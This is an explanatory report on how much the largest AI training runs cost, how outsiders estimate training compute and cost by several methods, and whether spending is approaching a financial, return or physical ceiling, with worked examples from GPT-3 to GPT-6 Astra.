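# The cost of the largest AI training runs, and how to tell whether it is nearing a limit

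## What does a training run cost, and what would a capital ceiling be?

A training run is the continuous process that produces an AI model like those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Thousands of chips work together for weeks or months, adjusting the model's internal numbers until it performs well. Each year developers have used more chips for longer, which has raised the cost. According to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from Epoch AI, a research group that follows the industry, the computing used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and the cost of training is growing 3.5-fold a year. Growth at that pace cannot continue forever, but people in the field disagree about whether money will stop it, and when.

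### Inside a training run

A run begins with pretraining. The model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which start at random values. It predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) at each point in a collection of text. Software compares each prediction with the actual next token, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes pretraining as training a predictor on a very large body of data, and regards most other techniques as ways of using what it learns.

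Reinforcement learning follows. The model attempts tasks such as maths or programming problems, a checker scores each attempt, and the software adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) gives an unusually full account of one such model. The company pretrained the model on 30 trillion tokens, using about 8,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, and then trained it on another 3.55 trillion tokens weighted more toward science, mathematics and code. Thousands of steps of reinforcement learning then produced three specialist models (one for scientific reasoning, one for coding with tools, and one for helpfulness and safety), which the company combined into one.

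A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as a multiplication, and training compute is the total number of FLOP in a run. An H100, the Nvidia chip that the industry uses as a standard reference, can perform about 10^15 FLOP a second at its peak, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for other chips. The share of peak speed that a run achieves is its utilisation, and 40% is a common assumption for pretraining. On that assumption, *Slowdown After 2028* (Nesov, 2025) puts OpenAI's GPT-4, which finished pretraining in 2022, at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. A dollar buys fewer FLOP in reinforcement learning, which uses chips less fully because the model has to write long answers before they can be scored.

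### Why developers kept paying

Developers had a reason to expect that larger runs would work. Researchers had found scaling laws: curves, which they fit to finished runs, that relate a model's error to its training compute. Microsoft AI uses a standard form:

L = A · C^(−α) + E

Here L is the loss, the model's average error in predicting text it has not seen, and C is the compute. E is the part of the error that no amount of compute removes, because text is never fully predictable. A and α are constants that researchers estimate from the data. Each tenfold rise in C multiplies the removable part of the error by the same fraction, 10^(−α). If α were 0.05, for example, each tenfold rise would cut the removable error by about 11%, and halving it would take a millionfold rise.

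The curve is useful because a developer can fit it on cheap runs and predict roughly what an expensive one will achieve. Microsoft AI does this with a "ladder" of models of increasing size, and looks for design changes whose advantage persists as the models grow. Few industrial projects this large come with such a forecast before anyone pays for them. But the curve predicts error, and nobody has an equally good one for what customers will pay when the removable error falls by another 11%.

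Reinforcement learning seems to follow a similar pattern, though the evidence is newer. In 2025 Nesov found no public sign that it scaled usefully beyond a modest amount of training. Microsoft AI has since reported steady gains over thousands of steps, with performance rising in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of training. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, described the same pattern across a wide range of tasks in Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*.

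### One cluster, four costs

"The cost of a run" can mean at least four different sums. In a hypothetical example, a developer uses a cluster of 100,000 chips, costing $40,000 each installed, for 100 days on one run. The total of $4 billion is plausible, if a little low, since Nesov put a system of 100,000 H100s at $4–5 billion with everything included. At 40% utilisation, H100s would perform about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP in that time, about 17 times the GPT-4 figure.

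| Cost basis | What it counts | The hypothetical run |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase cost | Full price of the cluster | 100,000 × $40,000 = $4 billion |
| Rental cost | The same chip-hours at cloud prices | 240 million hours × $2.50 = $600 million |
| Amortised cost | The part of the purchase price used up during the run, plus energy | $4 billion × 100 days ÷ 4 years = $274 million, plus about $27 million for energy |
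| Development cost | The final run plus experiments, failed runs and staff | About $360 million to $1.2 billion for computing, plus staff |

The gap between purchase cost and amortised cost is the widest, because the developer still owns the chips when the run ends. In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated that the hardware for GPT-4 cost $800 million to acquire, while the run used up about $40 million in hardware value and energy. The purchase cost was therefore 20 times the amortised cost, compared with nearly 15 times in the hypothetical case before energy is included. The energy figure in the table is based on their finding that electricity averages 9% of the amortised total.

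Amortised cost also depends on how fast chips are assumed to lose value. The table spreads their price evenly over four years. Cottier and colleagues instead reduce a chip's value, by about 28% in the first year, as newer chips offer more performance per dollar. Applying their formula to brand-new chips raises the $274 million to about $350 million.

Rental cost is higher because the cloud company's price has to cover electricity, networking and a profit. Cottier and colleagues found that rental estimates were about twice as high as amortised ones on average, and the gap here is similar. The $2.50 rate is a guess, and rental prices change. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives a median of $1.60 an hour in November 2026 for the group of chips that includes the H100, and $5.45 for the newest group. At those rates, 240 million chip-hours would cost $384 million or $1.3 billion, although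 the newest chips do far more work in an hour. Rental prices can also rise as chips age. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported a 40% rise in H100 rental prices in 2026, when any amortisation schedule would have the chip losing value.

Development cost is the hardest to estimate. Cottier and colleagues used a range of 1.2 to 4 times the final run for all the computing behind a model, and the table's figures come from that range. Staff costs, including equity, made up 29–49% of the total for the four models they examined, but they warned against applying that proportion to later models.

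The final run looks smaller still when compared with a company's total spending on research compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024 (computing for experiments and training, not for serving users), and only about a tenth of that on the final runs of released models. The share was 23% at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers. These budgets also pay for basic research and for models that are never released, so they are not the development cost of any one model. If OpenAI's proportion held, a company that spent $600 million on a final run would have a research compute budget of about $6 billion.

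The choice between purchase cost and amortised cost also affects forecast dates. With costs rising 3.5-fold a year, the factor of 15 between the two measures equals a little over two years of growth. Two people who agree on every fact about the chips can therefore disagree by two years about when a run will cost $10 billion, if one means purchase cost and the other means amortised cost.

### What would count as a ceiling

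A capital ceiling is a level of spending on one run that developers do not exceed. It is a funding limit if investors and lenders will not supply more money, and a return limit if the money is available but developers do not expect a larger run to earn back its cost.

A toy example from Amodei's conversation with Patel shows how a company can hit a funding limit with no sign of a return limit. A model costs $1 billion to train. The next year it brings in $4 billion and costs $1 billion to serve, so it makes $2 billion over its life. But in that same year the company is spending $10 billion to train the successor, and the current model provides only $3 billion of that. If outsiders won't cover the remaining $7 billion, the company has hit a funding limit even though the current model was very profitable.

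The return limit comes from the shape of the scaling law. Amodei imagines a company with $100 billion a year to spend on computing, half of it for training. Moving another $20 billion into training raises the compute by a factor of 1.4. With the illustrative α of 0.05, that reduces the removable error by less than 2%. Amodei thinks the $20 billion may do more good if spent on serving customers or hiring engineers. Patel objected that a rival's spending changes the calculation, since a company earns its margin by having a better model than the alternatives, and that even a small gain in a very capable system could be worth a great deal.

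The return limit is tighter because developers have to commit to data centres a year or two before they know what demand will be. Amodei said Anthropic would go bankrupt if it bought computing on the assumption that its revenue would keep growing tenfold a year, and growth was instead fivefold or came a year late. In a 2025 essay on lead times, Epoch AI made the related argument that, with returns this uncertain, investors will increase their investment perhaps tenfold at a time and wait for results after each increase.

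A limit can also be physical, when the developer has the money and expects a profit but the chips or the electricity do not exist. When Patel asked why Anthropic had not signed for $10 trillion of computing from mid-2027, Amodei first gave a physical reason ("it can't be produced") and then cited the risk of bankruptcy. In its essay, Epoch AI estimated that a large data centre takes one to two years to build and a new cutting-edge chip factory takes four to five. In a later analysis, Epoch AI added that the top developers have so far been able to grow faster than the world's stock of AI chips, but that once they hold most of that stock, their growth will depend on total production.

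A physical limit can look like a shortage of money, because scarcity raises prices and a fixed budget then buys a smaller run. The question is whether a developer with more money could have obtained the chips in time.

A funding limit depends mostly on purchase cost, since somebody has to put up the whole $4 billion before the run can start, even if the developer only leases the chips. A return limit depends on development cost and what the model earns. Much of the argument about AI finance is about purchase cost. *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) named investment as a key potential bottleneck. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) found that lenders had put up nearly $50 billion for Anthropic's chips and data centres, and judged that financing was unlikely to be the immediate constraint. The Information, reporting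 on a panel of cloud-company executives, called capital the primary bottleneck. Epoch AI and The Information were both writing about data centres, which serve customers as well as train models, so neither view translates directly into a ceiling on a single run.

### What depends on the answer

Spending on training must hit a ceiling eventually, because computing has been growing threefold a year, far faster than the economy. Amodei expects AI to raise economic growth to perhaps 10–20% a year, but says that "at some point you run out of money in the economy." People disagree about whether the ceiling is close enough to matter in the next few years.

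A capital ceiling would matter because many forecasts of AI progress assume that training compute will keep growing, and most of that growth comes from higher spending. On its dashboard, Epoch AI attributes progress mainly to scale and expects the trends to continue through 2030. By its figures, training compute grows fivefold each year, and spending accounts for a factor of 3.5. If spending on runs stopped growing, developers would have to rely mainly on better chips, which Epoch AI estimates deliver 49% more performance per dollar each year. A tenfold increase in compute, which now takes about 17 months, would then take nearly six years.

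Nesov makes the starkest case for a ceiling. He argues that funding cannot sustain the current pace of growth beyond about 2029 without a transformative commercial success. He calculates that training systems grow about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, and that another 2,000-fold increase from cheaper chips alone would take until about 2050.

Better methods can also lower a model's error. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined OpenAI's record of 13 models and found that their loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Under the scaling law above, steady growth in compute makes loss fall more and more slowly, so a speedup that large takes a jump in compute, better methods, or both.

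## How do outsiders estimate the cost of a run?

Developers rarely publish what a run cost, so outsiders estimate it, usually in two steps. They first estimate the training compute in FLOP, then work out how many chip-hours it would take and multiply by the price per chip-hour. If the FLOP estimate is three times too high, the cost estimate will be too, even if the price is accurate.

### Estimating the compute

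Many compute figures in circulation come from Epoch AI's database of more than 3,500 models. *Estimation*, part of the database's documentation, describes three methods for estimating a model's training compute when its developer has not published it.

Epoch AI prefers to count operations where it can. When a language model processes a token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two FLOP. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, so the total is six per parameter per token:

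C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, including repeats. GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model of 2020, had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, so training it took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP.

Many newer models are mixtures of experts, in which only a few sections of the model (the "experts") process each token. For these models, N must count only the active parameters. Suppose a model has 1 trillion parameters, of which 50 billion are active at a time, and trains on 30 trillion tokens, as Microsoft AI's model did in its main pretraining phase. The formula gives 9 × 10^24 FLOP. Someone who knew only the total parameter count would get 1.8 × 10^26, 20 times too high.

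The formula is approximate even with the right N, because it leaves out some computation that grows with the length of the text the model processes. It also fits reinforcement learning poorly, because the model has to generate the answers it learns from. Outsiders often can't use it for the largest commercial models, because the developers keep both N and D secret.

The alternative is to work from the hardware:

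C ≈ number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Epoch AI illustrates this with ImageGPT, an OpenAI image model from 2020. OpenAI said that training iGPT-L, one of the larger versions, took the equivalent of roughly 2,500 days on a single V100, an older Nvidia chip with a peak of 125 trillion FLOP a second. Assuming 30% utilisation, that comes to 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

Outsiders usually have to guess utilisation, but this adds limited uncertainty because large runs typically achieve 30–50%. Not knowing the number of chips or the length of the run adds much more. For GPT-4, both numbers come from a leak. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, data that SemiAnalysis examined suggest that OpenAI used around 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 has a peak of 312 trillion FLOP a second, so if those figures are right, 95 days would give 1.9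 × 10^25 FLOP at 30% utilisation and 3.2 × 10^25 at 50%. Nesov's figure of about 2 × 10^25 is near the bottom of that range.

Peak speed also depends on the number format, which is how many bits the chip uses to store each number. An H100 works about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and Epoch AI counts an operation in either format as one FLOP. Two runs that use the same chips for the same number of days can therefore cost the same even if one performs twice as many FLOP.

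When neither a model's size nor its hardware is public, Epoch AI can still make a rough estimate of its training compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute, using models whose compute is known. It then reads off the compute at which the curve matches the undisclosed model's score. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks where possible, and checks that the estimate changes little when it leaves out some of the scores.

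But a model can also score well because its developer found better methods, and this procedure would count that improvement as extra compute. Epoch AI tries to limit this error by fitting the curves to models of similar efficiency. To estimate compute for the leading models of 2024, it used only models about as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family, or better. Finding suitable comparisons must be harder in 2026, when OpenAI's loss has been falling much faster than before. Epoch AI also warns against using these estimates to study how benchmark scores depend on compute, because it derived the estimates from those scores.

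Epoch AI gives each entry one of three confidence labels, meant as 90% intervals. A "Confident" figure should be within a factor of 3 of the truth in either direction, a "Likely" one within a factor of 10, and a "Speculative" one within a factor of about 30. Epoch labels GPT-4 Speculative. Taken literally, that label means a run estimated at 2 × 10^25 FLOP could have used anything from 6 × 10^23 to 6 × 10^26. But the label can overstate the doubt about compute, because it applies to whichever is least certain of the compute, the parameter count and the dataset size. A model whose compute is better known can be labelled Speculative because its parameter count is a guess.

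### Turning compute into money

Cottier and colleagues built the most detailed public method for the second step. They started with 796 notable models and kept the 276 that had compute estimates and dated from October 2015 to the end of 2023. From these, they selected the models that ranked among the ten largest by compute when they came out. That left 41 models in the paper's main analysis, though Epoch AI counts 45 in its online summary. The team also collected 52 purchase prices and 90 rental prices, covering 24 types of chip.

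Their preferred method, amortised cost, begins with what a working chip costs once it is part of a cluster:

Installed cost per chip = chip price × 1.64 × 1.23

The factor of 1.64 covers the rest of the server, and 1.23 covers the network that connects the servers. The chip then loses value as newer ones offer more for the money:

Value at start of run = installed cost × 10^(−0.14 × age in years)

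Amortised hardware cost = value at start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.322

There are 8,760 hours in a year, so the middle term converts chip-hours into chip-years. The last factor is the yearly rate at which value drains away (0.14 multiplied by the natural logarithm of 10). For a new chip, it amounts to writing off the price over about three years. Energy comes on top:

Energy cost = chip-hours × rated power × share of rated power in use × data-centre overhead × electricity price

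Cottier and colleagues assume that Nvidia chips draw 75% of their rated power on average, and that cooling and power distribution add 10% at the largest companies' data centres.

GPT-4 is a worked example of the method. An A100 cost $15,000 in 2020, or about $30,300 installed, so 25,000 of them would have cost about $760 million. The published estimate is $800 million. Cottier and colleagues allow 90 days for delivery after a chip goes on sale, so OpenAI's chips would have been about 1.75 years old at the start of the run, which ended in August 2022. By then each was worth about $17,200. Running 25,000 chips for 95 days takes 57 million chip-hours, or 6,500 chip-years, which puts the hardware cost at $36 million. If each chip and its share of the server had a rated power of 0.8 kilowatts, and electricity cost 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, energy would add $3 million. The total of $39 million is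 close to the $40 million that Cottier and colleagues published.

Changing the assumed depreciation rate has two effects on the estimate that partly cancel. A faster rate makes the chips worth less when the run starts, but the run then uses up a larger share of their remaining value. When Cottier and colleagues lowered the rate from 0.14 to 0.10, their estimates fell by 15% on average. When they raised it to 0.18, the estimates rose by 10%. For a run on brand-new chips, only the second effect applies, so the same changes would move the hardware cost by nearly 30% either way.

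On average, AI chips account for 44% of the amortised cost of a final run, the rest of the server for 29%, the network between servers for 17%, and energy for 9%. The method leaves out the data-centre building and its staff, the purchase of training data, and interest on any loan that paid for the chips. Interest may have been a small omission for GPT-4, but it matters more now that lenders have provided tens of billions of dollars for AI hardware.

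The rental method is far simpler:

Rental cost = chip-hours × price per chip-hour

Choosing the rental price takes most of the work. Cottier and colleagues looked up the price of the relevant chip shortly before the run, at the cloud company the developer probably used (Microsoft for OpenAI, for example). They used the list price for a three-year commitment, even for runs that lasted a month or two, because they judged it closest to what a developer would really pay. When they asked cloud companies for quotes, they found that prices were negotiable and could be far below the public ones. Rental estimates come out higher than amortised ones, so the choice of method matters a great deal for the cost of a single model, but either method can be used to draw a trend because both give almost the same rate of growth.

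Their third method covers the whole development of a model. It multiplies the computing for the final run by 1.2 to 4, with a median of 2.2, to account for experiments and failed runs. The evidence for this multiplier is thin. The smaller versions of GPT-3 added at least 14% to the computing for its main run. Smaller models took about 63% of the computing for BLOOM, an open model from an international research collaboration. Meta's developers estimated that OPT-175B cost roughly twice as much in total as its final run. All three models are from 2022 or earlier.

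Staff costs require even more guesswork. Cottier and colleagues counted the contributors whom each developer listed (25 for GPT-3, 284 for GPT-4 and 941 for Google's Gemini Ultra). For most models, they assumed that a typical contributor spent about 20% of full-time hours on the project, at a median cost of $330,000 a year including equity. For GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, the results were:

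| Part of development cost | Share of the total |
|---|---|
| Computing hardware | 47–64% |
| Research and engineering staff, with equity | 29–49% |
| Energy | 2–6% |

Without equity, the staff share falls to between a fifth and a third. With equity, Gemini Ultra has the highest staff share, at 49%, which Cottier and colleagues suspect is unusual. Google's long list of contributors raises the staff estimate, and its cheap in-house chips lower the hardware estimate.

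Cottier and colleagues found only two developers that had published enough to check these methods against a known cost. BLOOM's developers had about $3 million for the whole project, and the final run used 37% of the project's energy, which suggests that the run cost about $1.2 million. The amortised method gives $0.8 million and the rental method $2 million. Meta's logbook for OPT-175B records 793.5 hours at $2,500 an hour, or $1.98 million. The amortised method gives $0.7 million for that run, about a third of the recorded cost, and the rental method gives $1.5 million.

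These are respectable results for estimates from public information, but both runs were hundreds of times cheaper than the largest ones today. For models trained on Nvidia-type chips, Cottier and colleagues give a 90% range for the amortised cost of 0.3 to 4 times their central estimate. Their range for the purchase cost is narrower, at 0.5 to 2 times, because it doesn't depend on the length of the run.

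### GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra under each method

Stanford's AI Index, an annual statistical report, gives rental-method estimates made with Epoch AI for GPT-4 and for Gemini Ultra, Google's largest model of 2023. The last row of the table combines results from Cottier and colleagues. The GPT-4 figure is their $90 million estimate for hardware over the whole development, divided by hardware's 47–64% share of the total. The Gemini Ultra figure is the cost of the final run multiplied by 2.2, plus staff costs at 49% of the total.

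| Method | GPT-4 | Gemini Ultra |
|---|---|---|
| Amortised hardware and energy, final run | $40 million | $30 million |
| Cloud rental, final run (AI Index) | Just under $80 million | $192 million |
| Whole development, with staff | About $140–190 million | About $130 million |

GPT-4 cost a third more than Gemini Ultra on an amortised basis, but at rental prices Gemini Ultra cost more than twice as much as GPT-4. The rental figure is twice the amortised one for GPT-4, which is typical, and more than six times for Gemini Ultra.

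This is mostly because Google designs its own chips, called TPUs, and does not sell them. It rents them to customers at a price that includes its profit, but it does not pay that price itself. To estimate what a fourth-generation TPU costs Google, Cottier and colleagues averaged two figures. They got about $2,200 by scaling down the manufacturing cost of an H100, and about $12,100 from the selling price of a comparable Nvidia chip. The average (a geometric mean) is about $5,200.

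If the higher price were right, Gemini Ultra's amortised cost would rise from $30 million to about $70 million, still well under half of the AI Index figure. Both estimates are valid because they measure different costs. An outsider repeating the run on Google's cloud at list prices would have needed about $192 million. Google itself used up perhaps $30 million of hardware and electricity, or up to $150 million at the top of the range that Cottier and colleagues give for TPU models. Comparing the rental cost of one company's model with the amortised cost of another's can put them in the wrong order, so anyone naming the most expensive model of 2023 needs to say which cost they mean.

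### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. That December, Our World in Data, a statistics site that charts Epoch AI's database, reported that Astra had the highest compute estimate of any model, about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP. Other runs may have been larger, because about half of the notable models in the database have no compute estimate, including many of the newest leading ones.

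Outsiders usually convert such a figure into money as if the developer had used H100s. An H100 can perform at most 989 trillion 16-bit FLOP a second. At 40% utilisation, it performs about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP an hour, so Astra would have taken about 660 million chip-hours. That would cost $0.66 billion at $1 per chip-hour and $1.3 billion at $2. The lower rate is close to an owner's cost, since a chip that costs $40,000 installed and lasts four years costs $1.14 an hour before energy. The higher rate is closer to a rental price, though somewhat above Sarı's latest median for H100-class chips.

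But OpenAI used newer chips than the H100. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that the company had used more than 100,000 GPUs (the type of chip that includes the H100) at its Stargate site in Texas. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, identified them as Grace Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, in systems that link 72 chips together. Second-hand reports of hardware can easily be wrong. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* gives the correct unit in its headline, but its text refers to 100,000 server racks, which at 72 chips per rack would mean 7.2 million chips.

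A Grace Blackwell chip peaks at about 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP a second with 16-bit numbers and twice that with 8-bit numbers. In the table, the compute is fixed at 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP and everything else varies. The prices are $2 an hour for H100s and $4 for Blackwell chips, a guess at what a very large customer might pay.

| Chip | Number format | Utilisation | Chip-hours | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
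| H100 | 16-bit | 40% | 660 million | $1.3 billion |
| H100 | 16-bit | 30% | 880 million | $1.8 billion |
| H100 | 16-bit | 50% | 530 million | $1.1 billion |
| H100 | 8-bit | 40% | 330 million | $0.7 billion |
| Blackwell | 16-bit | 40% | 260 million | $1.0 billion |
| Blackwell | 8-bit | 40% | 130 million | $0.5 billion |

The highest estimate in the table is more than three times the lowest. The chip generation matters least, because newer chips do more work in an hour but also cost more to rent. Using Blackwell chips at $5 an hour would make the run no cheaper than using H100s at $2. The number format changes the estimate by a factor of two, and OpenAI has little reason to disclose which format it used.

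Everything above assumes that the figure of 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP is correct. Our World in Data published it without a method or a margin of error, but public information about Astra narrows down how Epoch AI could have reached it. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, notes that OpenAI has not disclosed Astra's size, so Epoch AI could not have calculated the figure directly from the number of parameters and tokens. Estimating from the hardware works much better. At 40% utilisation with 16-bit numbers, 100,000 Blackwell chips perform 10^20 FLOP a second and would reach 9.4 × 10^26 in 109 days. Large runs ordinarily take about that long (GPT-4 took 90 to 100 days, if the leak was right), so Epoch AI probably started from the chip count, perhaps with benchmark scores as a check.

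When the H100 was still the standard chip, Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that a run of 10^27 FLOP would take at least 200,000 GPUs. That is consistent with using 100,000 Blackwell chips, which are equal to about 250,000 H100s at 16 bits.

Epoch AI typically rates confidence in an estimate as "Speculative" when it rests almost entirely on plausible ranges for unreported facts, such as training time and hardware. There is more public evidence for Astra than for GPT-4, because OpenAI and Nvidia have both spoken publicly about the chips, but the length of the run, the number format and the utilisation are still unknown. A "Likely" label would be defensible, though Epoch could plausibly choose "Speculative" instead.

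The chip count gives a narrower range than the Speculative label implies. If OpenAI used 100,000 chips for 60 days, at 30% utilisation and with 16-bit numbers, the run took 3.9 × 10^26 FLOP. If it used them for 180 days, at 50% utilisation and with 8-bit numbers, the run took ten times as much. Epoch AI's estimate is in the lower part of that range.

Some weak evidence suggests that the true figure is higher. *GPT 6*, a page on the commentary site LifeArchitect, puts the start of training around January 2026 and the end of pretraining around July, but gives no source. Six months of training on all 100,000 chips, at 40% utilisation and with 16-bit numbers, would use about 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP. Artificial Analysis lists April 2026 as the latest date covered by Astra's training data, which fits a run still going that spring but does not show when it began.

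Cost is easier to estimate than compute because the developer pays for chips by the hour, regardless of the number format or how busy the engineers keep them. With 100,000 chips, a 60-day run takes 144 million chip-hours and a 180-day run takes 432 million. At $4 an hour, the bill would be between $0.6 billion and $1.7 billion, a threefold range compared with the tenfold range for compute. To improve the cost estimate, an outsider should try to find out how many days the run lasted before trying to refine the FLOP estimate.

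Mixing assumptions can be a mistake. If Epoch AI did calculate the run's compute from 100,000 chips at 40% utilisation and 16-bit speed, then dividing that compute by the same utilisation and speed recovers the 260 million chip-hours it started with, and any error in the utilisation or the format cancels out. Dividing by the 8-bit speed instead would halve the cost estimate and imply a run of 54 days, which nobody had estimated.

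The other measures of cost follow from those 260 million chip-hours. If each Blackwell chip cost $55,000 installed and was new when the run began, the cluster would have cost $5.5 billion to buy. The amortised cost of the run would be about $530 million for hardware, or about $580 million including energy at its average share. With the multiplier for experiments and failed runs, computing for the whole development would cost between $0.7 billion and $2.3 billion, excluding staff.

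These figures may not include reinforcement learning. Aidan Clark of OpenAI, whom Siegler quotes, was talking about pretraining when he mentioned the 100,000 GPUs. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* counts the whole final run as training compute, including the training that follows pretraining. But the database's documentation lists a separate column for fine-tuning, which is further training on a finished base model. If the estimate for Astra covers only pretraining, and OpenAI used 50% more chip-hours on top of that for reinforcement learning, every figure here except the purchase cost would rise by 50%.

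## How much have the largest runs cost so far?

GPT-3 cost about $2 million to train in 2020. Grok 4, which xAI released five years later, cost about $500 million. Both figures are amortised costs in 2023 dollars from Epoch AI's table of model costs. GPT-6 Astra probably cost more, but the table has no figure for it.

Each model below had a higher compute estimate than any before it.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Cost | Cost basis | Confidence in compute |
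|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 | $2 million | Amortised | High |
| Jurassic-1-Jumbo (AI21 Labs) | August 2021 | 3.7 × 10^23 | $0.8 million | Amortised | High |
| Megatron-Turing NLG (Microsoft, Nvidia) | October 2021 | 8.6 × 10^23 | $4 million | Amortised | High |
| PaLM (Google) | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10^24 | $3 million | Amortised | High |
| GPT-3.5 (OpenAI) | November 2022 | 2.6 × 10^24 | $5 million | Amortised | Low |
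| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | $40 million | Amortised | Low |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra (Google) | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10^25 | $30 million | Amortised | Low |
| Grok-3 (xAI) | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | None listed | None | High |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | $500 million | Amortised | Low |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | September 2026 | 9.4 × 10^26 | About $580 million, or $1.0 billion | Amortised, or rental at $4 an hour; both calculated from 260 million chip-hours | Low |

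The grades for GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and Grok-3 come from Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP. The other grades follow the same pattern. They are high where the developer published the model's size and the amount of training data, and low where outsiders had to work from leaks, vague statements or a chip count. Grok-3's high grade seems too high, since the evidence is mostly public statements by xAI and Musk.

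One possible record-holder, Google's FLAN model from September 2021, is missing. Epoch AI lists FLAN at 2.0 × 10^24 FLOP and $200,000. It lists LaMDA, a closely related Google model, at the same cost but less than a fifth of the compute, so one of FLAN's two figures is probably wrong.

The largest run by compute is not always the most expensive. PaLM used eight times as much compute as GPT-3 but cost one and a half times as much. GPT-3, at about $4 million, was cheaper than OpenAI Five, a system OpenAI had trained to play a video game.

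Cost estimates are also much scarcer than compute estimates. Epoch AI's cost table has no model between Grok-2 in August 2024 and Grok 4 in July 2025, and none after that. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts costs from the same database through July 2026. It shows the highest cost up roughly tenfold since GPT-4, about the level Grok 4 had reached a year earlier. What outsiders know about the cost of the largest runs since mid-2024 therefore depends heavily on Grok 4.

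Epoch AI estimated that training that model took 246 million H100-hours. Renting the chips at about $2 an hour would have cost $490 million, and the amortised cost of owning them, including electricity, came to the same amount. Rental estimates are usually about twice as high as amortised ones, but H100 rental prices had presumably fallen close to an owner's cost by then.

The compute estimate for Grok 4 is harder to reconcile with the estimated GPU-hours. At full 16-bit speed, 246 million H100-hours would yield 8.8 × 10^26 FLOP, so the estimated 5 × 10^26 implies 57% utilisation, which is unusually high. Either xAI did some of the work with 8-bit numbers or one of the estimates is off. Both are based on xAI's statements, which Epoch AI says are often vague.

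### Why the published growth rates differ

Cottier and colleagues found that the amortised cost of the largest runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 95% range of 2.0 to 3.1. In November 2026, Epoch AI's dashboard showed growth of 3.5-fold a year. Over five years, costs would grow 80-fold at the first rate and 525-fold at the second.

The higher rate follows almost exactly from two other numbers on Epoch AI's dashboard. If training compute grows 5-fold a year and a dollar spent on chips buys 1.49 times as much performance each year, then:

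Growth in cost ≈ growth in compute ÷ growth in performance per dollar = 5 ÷ 1.49 ≈ 3.4

The chip figure is in constant dollars, so adding inflation of 3% a year would bring the result to 3.5, although rounding could explain the difference just as well. The uncertainty in the compute trend matters more. Epoch AI's 90% range for that trend is 4-fold to 6-fold, which implies cost growth of 2.7-fold to 4-fold. If Epoch AI derived its 3.5 this way, the number restates the compute trend and is not separate evidence of what developers paid.

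The lower rate covers the ten largest models at any time from 2016 to 2023, whereas the 5-fold compute trend starts in 2020 and uses the top five. The growth rate also depends heavily on the starting point. Cost grew 2.9-fold a year between GPT-3 and Grok 4, but 2.4-fold a year when measured from OpenAI Five, which came out five months before GPT-3.

The cost and compute figures for individual models are consistent with the dashboard's figure for performance per dollar, which improved 1.49-fold a year. From GPT-3 to Grok 4, compute grew 4.2-fold a year and cost grew 2.9-fold, which implies that performance per dollar improved 1.44-fold a year, though the dashboard's figure covers a different period.

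Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) put growth in the purchase cost of the largest training cluster at about 3-fold a year. Purchase cost should grow more slowly than amortised cost whenever runs are getting longer, because a longer run uses up more of the same chips' useful life without requiring new ones.

Growth of about 3-fold a year best summarizes the existing cost estimates for particular models since 2020. The dashboard's figure of 3.5-fold is possible, but only if compute kept growing 5-fold a year, and the latest records don't show that.

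### Has growth slowed since Grok 4?

OpenAI released Astra 14 months after Grok 4 came out. Astra's estimated training compute is 1.9 times Grok 4's, which is growth of about 1.7-fold a year. If the record had grown 5-fold a year over those 14 months, it would have reached 3.2 × 10^27 FLOP, more than three times the estimate for Astra.

Errors in the two estimates could explain much of this. If Grok 4 was trained at 40% utilisation in 16-bit format, its 246 million chip-hours produced only 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP, and the growth rate rises to 2.4-fold a year. If Astra's run lasted six months, it would total 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP, which would raise the rate to about 2.7-fold a year even with Grok 4's published figure. The top of Astra's plausible range, 3.9 × 10^27 FLOP, is above the trend.

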